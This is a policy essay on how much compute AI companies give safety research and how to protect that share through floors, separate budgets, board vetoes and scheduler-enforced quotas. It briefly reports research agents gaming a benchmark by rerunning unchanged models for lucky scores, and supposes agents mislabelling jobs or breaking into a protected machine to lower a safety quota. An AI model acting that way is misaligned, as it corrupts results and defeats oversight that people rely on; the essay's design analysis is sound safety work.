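On 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. Five US senators had requested this kind of figure from OpenAI two years earlier. Anthropic published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that AI companies track how much of their research AI systems do, how well people oversee those systems, and how the companies divide their compute.

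Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Outsiders can, in principle, count chips and hours, unlike good ideas. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic discussed using such a count to reserve compute for safety work or to limit how much compute AI research agents may use.

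### What the figures count

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations as Anthropic's examples of safety work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that the figure excludes the compute used to run safety classifiers. Ghaffary described the figure as compute for "safety monitoring", which is misleading because classifiers do much of a company's monitoring.

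Soni reports that Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. How much the figures understate safety's share depends on how much of this work there was. If it took 10 percent of research compute, crediting half of that to safety would raise the share from 6 to 11 percent. Somebody at Anthropic also has to judge whether a project's benefits are equal or lean to one side.

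Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes, writing five weeks after the announcement, took it as the share of Anthropic's research compute used for AI-driven research. Soni, IT之家, Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* took it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. Ghaffary's range of 6 to 12 percent, "depending on the type of research being done", also treats both numbers as safety shares. These journalists all worked from the same announcement, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the figure is accurate. But five of them are unlikely to have misread it in the same way, so the 12 percent is almost certainly safety's share of the smaller pool, the compute used for AI-driven research.

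On that reading, AI-driven research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute, since 12 percent of half the total is already the full 6 percent. Safety was also a larger share of AI systems' work than of people's work. One possible reason is that people still direct the largest training runs, which use much compute for capability.

### One week at one company

A single week's figure can mislead because large training runs start and end. Suppose one run takes half of a company's research compute and safety experiments take 6 percent. If the run ends and its chips go to customers the following week, the same experiments make up 12 percent of research compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July and another in August or September, so the timing of its runs could well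 have affected the figure. The week was also before Anthropic moved more than 100 extra staff to safety and security in the autumn, and compute for their projects may have moved with them.

Anthropic made the measurements itself and decided which projects counted as safety. It plans to admit embedded evaluators, who would monitor these figures, and to publish its measurements regularly. A series would be much more informative than one week's measurement, because even a crude count can show a decline if the company keeps the same counting rule.

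OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published no comparable figure. OpenAI came closest when it released chip counts after the July incident, but it sorted them by model, not by purpose. Outside estimates can't fill the gap. Epoch AI tries to estimate how many chips the leading companies use, but says it has no great estimate for each of the five companies with the most. Even a total wouldn't show what the chips were used for.

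Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether 6 percent is high or low for the industry. Business Today reports that Anthropic thinks its rivals could publish similar data, although they have no standard method for doing so. For now, only Anthropic can be criticised for its number, which gives its rivals a reason not to publish theirs.

### A single pool of chips

Anthropic's share-sale filing of October 2026 allows the 6 percent to be converted into a fraction of all the company's compute. In a passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent of that paid for serving customers, down from 44 percent a year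 earlier. Free access to Claude accounted for no more than another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

If safety work received 6 percent of that $5.93 billion, it used about $360 million of compute in six months. That is roughly ten times the size of the UK's £27 million Alignment Project, the fund for independent research that OpenAI supported in February, but only about 4 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute.

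| Pool | Safety share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for AI-driven research | 12% | Anthropic's figure for one week in July |
| Compute for all AI research and development | 6% | Anthropic's figure for the same week |
| All compute | About 4% | Calculated from the 6% and the filing's spending for January to June |

The 4 percent figure is rough because the July week may not have been typical and internal use includes work unrelated to AI research.

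Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers. If the same compute can serve all three, the company could change the split quickly. Doubling safety work from 6 to 12 percent of research compute would reduce the share left for other research from 94 to 88 percent. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research grows with the square root of the compute it uses. On that assumption, the pace would fall by about 3 percent, a delay of 12 days a year. If the pace fell in proportion to compute, the delay would be about 25 days.

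The compute pool may be less flexible than Anthropic's phrase suggests. The company warns investors that it may be left with leased or dedicated equipment poorly suited to its needs if those needs change. Its executives may also see even a short delay as damaging. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the filing as Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

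### Whether safety research needs more chips

Anthropic argues that compute is an imperfect measure of how much a company invests in safety. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, and some of it depends more on human expertise. A researcher who designs a test for deception, or reads transcripts to find out why a model misbehaved, may need very few chips. A company could therefore double its safety staff while barely changing the share of its compute that goes to safety.

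Other safety work needs a lot of compute, as Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI suggests. A method that keeps a small model honest may fail on a large one, so researchers eventually have to test it on the large one. Monitoring also needs more compute as the activity it covers grows, although Anthropic's figure excludes at least part of that compute.

These views are compatible, because a field can need little compute on average and still lack enough for its largest experiments. A safety team that spends most of its time reading transcripts and occasionally wants to retrain a frontier model will have a small share of compute even if it gets every chip it asks for. Its share will look almost the same if executives refuse the occasional large request, even though that request may be for the experiment the team most needs to run.

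### When compute buys researchers

Automating research makes a small share of compute more worrying. Human researchers are paid salaries and use the company's chips for experiments, but AI agents also need chips to run. A team that relies on agents therefore loses researchers as well as experiments when it loses half its compute.

Suppose a team's output is the square root of the product of its labour and its experiment compute. If people supply all the labour, halving the team's compute reduces its output by 29 percent. If agents supply all the labour, and the team divides its compute between agents and experiments in a constant ratio, halving its compute reduces its output by 50 percent, because both labour and experiment compute are halved.

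The same formula shows how safety research could fall further behind capability research even if nobody cuts its budget. Suppose a company's safety teams have 20 percent of the researchers and 6 percent of the research compute, and capability teams have the rest. With human labour, capability research produces about 8 times as much as safety research. Once agents do all the work, safety's larger share of researchers no longer helps, and capability research produces about 16 times as much. The staffing figure is invented and the formula is crude, but the gap would widen at any company whose safety teams have a larger share of its researchers than of its research compute.

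Agents already supply a good deal of labour. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on a researcher's total output. He found that coding agents alone had more than doubled it, under standard economic assumptions and assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, but if he is roughly right, a safety researcher without enough compute to run agents would get less than half as much done as one with plenty.

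*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending only on experiment compute, not on research labour. The paper justifies this assumption partly by its simplicity, so the model isn't evidence that labour makes no difference. If the assumption is nearly true of safety research too, hiring more people or running more agents would do little for a team that lacked the chips to run its experiments.

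### What automated safety researchers achieved

An Anthropic study from August 2026 gives an idea of what this kind of compute can buy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train bad behaviour out of small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure:

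- sycophancy, or giving way to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, where a disguised request gets a harmful answer
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor checked that the code matched the paper and used no benchmark data. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings, so each could build on the others' methods.

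A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved, (new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. If a method left even one benchmark unimproved, it scored zero overall, which discouraged tricks that worked on only some benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

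On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

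The comparison favours the agents because they could test a method and use its score to improve it, while the people had to submit ideas untested. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of that many noisy scores will somewhat overstate how well the method works. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

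Each agent also cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours. Training all 1,601 methods in the study, at half an hour each, would have taken a single chip about 33 days, not counting evaluation. A company that uses hundreds of millions of dollars of safety compute can afford many such studies, so a small share of compute is probably enough for problems like these.

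The approach takes more resources on bigger models but still seems to work. Teams of 12 agents, given a week for each model, reduced all ten failures together in open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. Trained on that data, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The audit covers only those failures, so the result doesn't mean that Sonnet 5 did nearly as well as Anthropic's whole alignment process.

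Safety research could need more compute as it moves on to harder failures, the ones that matter most for controlling advanced systems. Chen and colleagues point out that some of these failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. A 48-hour run uses as much chip time as 96 of the study's half-hour runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

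### Work that compute cannot check

The study's agents had a score to improve, but many important safety questions have none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such questions could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no agent tried to sabotage the work. A flawed solution could be worse than none, because a company that doesn't know it still has a problem may go ahead and train a more dangerous model.

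Extra compute could make this worse if it produced more research than people had time to check. It could also help, for example by letting agents repeat one another's experiments, but agents built on the same model may miss the same errors. Compute can also be wasted. In the study by Chen and colleagues, monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

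Some critics of the AI companies argue that compute for automated safety research can't help at all, because an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to use and a weaker one would fail. The August study is evidence against this for failures that benchmarks can measure, since ordinary agents made real progress on them. It is much weaker evidence about the harder problems these critics have in mind.

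### METR's evidence on compute

METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, The Indian Express reports. METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But it had little confidence in that conclusion, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

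Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published report, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify. He said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

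METR's findings are about capability, so they don't establish whether Anthropic's safety researchers have enough chips, but they make it more important to find out. If capability research can keep accelerating with the compute it is likely to have, safety research must accelerate too or fall further behind. The share of compute that was adequate for safety research at last year's pace may not be adequate now.

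### Whether a low share shows neglect

Six percent is well below some recommendations. Gan mentions a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. But budgets include salaries, so safety's share of a company's budget could be closer to a third than its share of compute is. Anthropic also counted conservatively, and much safety work needs little compute, so the 6 percent doesn't show that the company neglects safety, though it also doesn't show that its safety teams have enough compute.

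The most useful extra figure would be how often companies grant safety teams' requests for more compute, compared with requests from capability teams. Six percent may be plenty if safety researchers can run nearly every experiment they think worthwhile, but it probably isn't if executives refuse half their requests and grant most of those from capability teams. This figure would also have helped to settle the dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team. It would be imperfect, because researchers who expect a refusal may stop asking.

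Companies could also publish how much agent compute they use per safety researcher and per capability researcher. A widening gap in favor of capability researchers would be an early sign that automation was helping capability research more. Staff numbers for both kinds of research would show how far a low share of compute for safety reflects work that mostly needs people.

Safety's share of compute would be more informative if companies reported it quarterly, with and without the largest training runs, and with a separate line for work that serves both safety and capability. The disclosure format Dean and Larsen propose would provide some of this detail. It would also help to know how much safety compute goes to work on failures that already affect customers, and how much to work on failures that researchers expect only in more capable models.

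## Commitments a company makes to itself

A company that publishes the share of its compute used for safety research can still cut that share. It could report 6 percent in one quarter and 3 percent in the next, and outsiders would learn of the cut too late to save the experiments. To protect the compute, the company has to promise in advance not to reassign it, and the promise has to be hard to break when a rival has released a better model and the company's own launch is late.

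AI companies have been making promises of this kind for only a few years. NASA and the oil company BP have a longer record. After a fatal accident at each, investigators looked at how managers under cost and schedule pressure had controlled safety spending.

### Safety budgets at NASA and BP

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam. One weakness was that the shuttle program funded the people who checked its safety.

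NASA had several chances to fix this. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made the agency set up separate safety offices, but NASA tied their funding to the programmes they oversaw. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority and enough staff. NASA opened a headquarters office within months, but its head had no direct authority, and safety work across the agency still relied on other programmes for funds. In 1990 Congress's auditors recommended central funding, which NASA had not introduced by the time Columbia flew its last mission.

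Meanwhile, the shuttle's budget and workforce had fallen by 40 percent in the 1990s, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Managers also adjusted safety limits to fit the schedule. Shortly before Columbia's last launch, NASA learned that some of the rings attaching the booster rockets to the fuel tank were too weak. After a cursory briefing, the chair of a meeting lowered the required safety factor from 1.4 to 1.25 so that the launch could go ahead. The rings didn't cause the accident, but the decision shows how easily a limit is relaxed when the person responsible for the schedule can change it. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board.

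The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that alone could waive technical standards and would decide which events counted as anomalies. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs.

At BP the pressure to cut spending came from higher up. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at the company's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Merritt (2007), who chaired the board, told Congress that BP's chief executive had ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending soon after BP acquired the refinery in 1999, although some of the sites it had acquired were old and in poor condition. BP's own auditors warned in 2003 of a "checkbook mentality", in which managers spent whatever money they had and did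 not ask for more to deal with the risks they had found.

EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that refinery executives set a further 25 percent budget "challenge" for 2005. The cuts reduced the number of operators and the training budget. Cost concerns also stopped attempts to replace a 1950s venting drum, from which fuel escaped on the day of the explosion.

BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety at Texas City. Its spokesman said the company's own investigation had not named funding as a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*. An inquiry by the company that made the cuts deserves less weight on this point than a federal one. But BP's objection has some merit, since many refineries cut costs and do not have explosions.

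Funding a safety office from headquarters, the remedy for NASA, protects it from a programme manager with a launch date. It would have done little for BP, where headquarters ordered the cut. An AI company is more like BP, because its top executives answer for revenue and feel the most pressure from rivals. A commitment that binds only the research managers below them leaves those executives free to take compute from safety research, and they have the strongest reasons to do so.

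Both cases come from inquiries into disasters, which leave out safety budgets that survived hard years, so they show how such budgets fail but not how often. The Columbia board tried to correct for this by also studying three organisations that manage high risk well. SpaceNews describes a congressional hearing on these organisations, with witnesses from the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, its submarine engineers and the Aerospace Corporation, which advises on rocket launches. Eccles's presentation on the Navy's submarine safety programme shows authority split between the manager responsible for the vessel, an independent technical authority and an independent safety authority. That supports the board's advice, although the Navy is not racing competitors to market.

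### Five tests

The two accidents suggest five questions to ask of any promise to protect safety compute.

1. What counts as safety work? The Columbia board told NASA's quality staff and a contractor to stop using "statistically deceptive definitions" of stray debris, such as a separate category called "processing debris". An AI company could improve its safety share in the same way by counting routine misuse checks as safety research.
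2. Which pool is it a share of? A safety office entitled to a fixed share of the shuttle's budget would have lost 40 percent of its money in the 1990s along with everyone else. A fixed amount has the opposite problem when the pool is growing, as OpenAI's 2023 pledge did. Promising a percentage of all experiment compute, together with a minimum number of chip-hours, guards against both.
3. Over what period does it apply? If a company must average 10 percent over a year, it can give safety research nothing for nine months and 40 percent in the last three, when the year's models may already be on sale.
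4. Who can change it? The person who lowered the safety factor for the shuttle's rings was trying to keep to a launch schedule.
5. What follows a breach? BP's auditors gave their warning two years before the explosion, but nobody had to do anything about it.

NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the investigators found that safety staff had mostly stayed silent. A right to object offers weak protection if staff need courage to use it. In 2002 a task force had proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to certify a shuttle for flight, so that no shuttle could launch without its consent. The Columbia board considered the proposal imperfect but agreed that such an office should be able to stop a launch.

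A promise that passed all five tests might look like this. Each quarter, the company gives at least 4 percent of the chip-hours on all its research clusters, or a stated number of chip-hours, whichever is greater, to projects that the head of safety registered before they began. Only a committee of outside directors can lower this minimum, and the reduction takes effect a quarter later. If the company falls short in a quarter, it can't start another large training run until it has made up the missing hours.

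### A compute floor in a published framework

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A company could add a compute floor to its framework in a single sentence. None of the leading companies is known to have done so, and a stronger promise in one company's framework did not last.

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if responsible developers paused while careless ones went ahead (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*). According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME article, the chief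 executive and the board approved the change unanimously. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

That same week, the Pentagon was threatening to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic relaxed other safeguards, but it isn't clear that the threat and the policy change were connected. Anthropic cited competition as its reason. The policy therefore failed the fourth test in the way critics of human control would expect, because the people it bound could rewrite it when keeping it became a disadvantage.

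A compute floor might last longer than a pledge to pause. A pause could make a company lose its place in the race, while a floor of a few percent would delay it by days, so executives would have less to gain by removing the floor. But removing it would also attract less attention. A company may still show restraint after it drops a written commitment. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run although no rule required it to.

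In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now sets "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards", as Duffy and Eadicicco quote it. If the company set such a goal for safety's share of compute, it could define precisely which work counts as safety, which pool of compute the share is taken from, and over what period it is measured. The only penalty for missing the goal would be embarrassment. The goal would still be an improvement, because a team short of chips could point to a published number.

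The company's other promises are less exact. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI, but he gave no figure and didn't specify which resources he was counting. In November he listed voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", including a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve its successors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the wait as absurdly short. According to the passage he quotes, Anthropic adopted the wait "as an experiment", so it can end the wait whenever it likes. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will also decide for itself whether its six-week delay has been long enough. Neither the wait nor the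 delay reserves any compute for safety.

According to *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026), Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to a fund for the public good, plus another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline it has yet to disclose. The additions are at the board's discretion, so the formula is weaker than it looks. But a promise of safety compute could likewise state a number, name the pool it comes from, and grow with the company.

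### A safety head with a separate budget

The Columbia board's remedy is easy to apply to compute. At the start of the year, a company's board would assign a block of compute to the head of safety, who could use it without asking the executives in charge of research or products. Those executives could borrow unused chips only with the safety head's consent. Of the devices considered here, only this one and the compute floor deal directly with compute.

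A head of safety needs control of a budget as well as a senior title. NASA's 1986 reform created a senior safety official at headquarters without changing who controlled the money. A head of safety who attends executive meetings but must request chips through the ordinary quarterly budget is in much the same position. One of OpenAI's founders led its Superalignment team, but executives could still refuse the team's requests.

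Whoever appoints the safety head can usually undo the arrangement. A chief executive might leave the budget alone but replace the safety head, or make it known that refusing requests to borrow compute would be unwelcome. In October 2026 three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry*. This is only their account, but a separate budget gives little protection if the safety head expects to be fired for using it. The board could reduce this risk by allowing only its outside directors to dismiss the safety head.

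A separate safety team with its own chips, managers and priorities may lose touch with the people training the models, and learn about a new method only after the company has built a product on it. In a related case, the Columbia board found that poor links between the engineers who analysed the foam strike and the managers running the mission had badly damaged communication. A company could pay for safety researchers' compute from a protected budget and still seat them with the capability teams.

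### Boards, trusts and founders' shares

A board committee could hold a veto over any decision by executives to cut safety research's compute below the floor. It would not choose experiments or divide the chips, so it would have work to do only when somebody wanted such a cut, which suits directors who meet a few times a year.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which cites the company's stock market filing. The article doesn't mention the committee having a veto over compute. The board could grant it one by resolution and later withdraw it the same way.

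Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It does not manage daily operations (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*) and cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). If executives cut safety compute, the trustees would have to find out, then persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the executives. That could take longer than the quarter in which the experiments were due to run.

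The trust could do more by acting in advance. It could appoint only directors who supported a compute floor, or press the company to write the floor into its charter so that nobody could lower it without the trust's consent. Neither step would require the trustees to understand individual experiments.

Another special share gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. This protects the company from investors who might want to cut safety spending, which removes one source of competitive pressure but leaves the pressure from rivals' releases and customers' demand for chips. The chief executive and the president are among the seven, so the share gives more power to some of the people a compute floor would have to restrain. The president, Daniela Amodei, also sits on the committee that handles board nominations, which KSL says is possible because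 Anthropic uses an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rules.

Public shareholders can't overturn these arrangements alone. But the filing also allows for the special shares to cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Anthropic's legal form is more durable but less specific. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. This lets directors spend money on safety that a purely commercial board might be reluctant to spend. But the duty doesn't set an amount, and a director could argue in good faith that beating competitors serves the public better than giving interpretability research another thousand chips.

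The value of a board's formal power depends on who can resist it. OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable shares forced a reversal within five days, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes. A veto over a few percent of the company's chips is much less likely to provoke a revolt than the dismissal of its chief executive, which is an argument for giving a board narrow powers it can use without risking the whole company.

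### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess it independently. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

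None of the four layers concerns how a company divides its compute. A signatory could halve the share it gives to safety research and still comply, as long as its controls kept working.

The accord is also easy to abandon. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, points out that the text uses "should" throughout and contains no deadlines, named auditors or consequences. It adds that the signatories already had all four layers in some form. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries more generally that outside tests and audits may lack enforcement power.

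The signatories' agreement to meet regularly and develop common standards may be the most useful part for safety compute. They could settle on a definition of safety research, or all adopt the same low minimum for safety compute. A shared minimum would address Kaplan's objection to unilateral commitments, but each company would still have to trust the others to keep to it.

### The case for a flexible share

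Some people who care about safety would still rather not set a fixed minimum share of compute for it. Researchers do not always have enough good experiments ready to fill their quota, and the chips reserved for them would then sit idle or run work of little value. A minimum also gives an executive who is one percentage point short a reason to relabel capability work with a plausible safety benefit as safety research, which closes the gap without reallocating any chips.

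The amount of compute that safety work needs also changes quickly. After the July incident, OpenAI briefly gave safety and security tests most of its Astra-class experiment chips. No sensible floor would have been that high beforehand, and one set during the crisis would have been too high by the autumn. BP's across-the-board cut is a warning here too, because it applied the same percentage to sites in very different condition.

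Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues more broadly for commitments that companies can revise, because waiting for research to establish the right rules could take decades. He compares early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds problems. He suggests that critics should worry less about gaps in the reasoning and more about how often companies update their frameworks and whether they settle the questions they have left open.

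Supporters of a floor can accept most of this, because a floor only has to keep the share from falling to a level that nobody would defend openly, not set the right amount of compute. A company that normally gives safety research 6 percent of its research compute could set the floor at 4 percent, and the rule would take effect only if executives tried to go lower. Even if every chip under the floor were wasted, losing that 4 percent would slow capability research by only about 2 percent, or roughly a week a year, under Gan's square-root assumption.

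Fixed review dates would let the company correct a bad number. Karnofsky's argument supports regular revision, but the Responsible Scaling Policy shows that a company can also revise a commitment because it has become inconvenient. Setting the review date a year ahead helps separate corrections from revisions made for convenience, because nobody knows when setting the date which rival will be in the lead at the review. The rules could also let executives raise the floor at any time but lower it only at a review, with published reasons and a delay before the change takes effect.

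With a low floor, executives may come to treat 4 percent as the proper amount and let a share that used to be 6 percent fall to the minimum. Companies can also relabel other work as safety research wherever the floor is set, and limiting this requires someone who can inspect the projects, such as an embedded evaluator.

### A quota in the scheduler

Once AI systems submit and schedule most experiments, a written commitment will have little effect unless the scheduling software enforces it. That software already assigns jobs to chips. A company could set a compute quota for safety research and have the software reject any plan that would leave the research below its quota at the end of the quarter, whether the request came from a vice president or an AI agent.

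Suppose the company has 100,000 chips for experiments and a floor of 4 percent, which reserves 4,000 for safety. For five weeks the safety teams have only enough work for 2,500. The scheduler lends the other 1,500 to interruptible capability jobs and records a debt of 7,500 chip-weeks. When the safety teams are ready, the scheduler gives them 5,500 chips for five weeks, which clears the debt. This answers much of the complaint about waste, because no chips sit idle. The company would need to limit how large the debt can grow, though, or executives could discourage safety projects all year and then let the debt lapse.

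The labels need as much protection as the number. If agents can label their own jobs as safety research, an agent with a capability goal may learn that the label gets it chips sooner. The scheduler should therefore take the label from a register that the head of safety controls, rather than from the agent. AI systems could still propose projects for the register and decide the order of approved ones.

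Only a named body should be able to change the quota. The company could require two digital keys, one held by the head of safety and the other by a director on the safety committee. Given OpenAI's July incident, the company should also store the quota on a machine that research agents can't write to.

An allocator could still fill a quota of chip-hours with old chips, or with gaps between larger jobs that are too short for a long experiment. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. If the quota covered only the ordinary clusters, safety researchers could receive all their hours and never run an experiment on the models that worry them most. The quota would have to apply separately to each cluster and type of chip.

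The other devices would each have a different part to play in an automated system.

| Device | Its part when AI systems schedule experiments | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Floor in a published framework | Supplies the number that the scheduler enforces | The company rewrites the framework and the setting together |
| Safety head with a separate budget | Registers safety projects and holds one key | Agents submit more proposals than the office can read |
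| Board committee with a veto | Holds the second key and gets an alert when anyone asks for a cut | Directors never hear about work that someone has mislabelled |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chooses most of the directors, who decide which of them holds the key | Trustees act too slowly to save a quarter's experiments |
| White House Accord | Its internal checkers and outside auditors could test whether the quota works | The accord does not require a quota |

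The quota would constrain an AI allocator much more than it would constrain the people who run the company. An AI system without the keys would have to break into a protected machine to lower the quota. A chief executive could order engineers to install a different scheduler, or replace the head of safety with someone more willing to use the key. The company could make this slower and more public by having the software notify all safety staff, the board and any outside evaluators whenever someone changes the quota or switches it off.

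## Legal minimum shares for safety, and who gives up the compute

A legal minimum would bind whoever divides the compute, human or AI. A chief executive couldn't undo it, as they could a quota the company set for itself. It would also reduce what each company sacrifices by funding safety research, because much of that sacrifice is falling behind rivals who don't fund it.

Suppose a company moves a fifth of its capability compute to safety research. If progress grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the company slows by about 11 percent and loses about 39 days of progress a year. If it did this alone, it would lose a three-month lead in a little over two years. If the law makes every company move a fifth, they all lose the same 39 days a year and the leader stays ahead.

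Without such a law, a company that slows down has to expect its rivals to carry on. Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap by its Gemini model the day before Anthropic announced the delay of its next model (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

A common rule also protects revenue. When only one company serves fewer customers, those it turns away can go to its rivals, but when every company does, prices rise. Gan cites short-run estimates that a 1 percent price increase cuts demand for language-model output by slightly more than 1 percent. If that holds for the whole market, an industry that served 10 percent less would charge about 10 percent more, and its revenue would hardly change. Over longer periods, customers may find substitutes, so revenue could fall further.

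### Minimums for customers and for safety

The most specific proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026, a week after the employees' open letter. The group wrote it in less than a week and calls it tentative. It would require US companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve external customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results and code they publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research.

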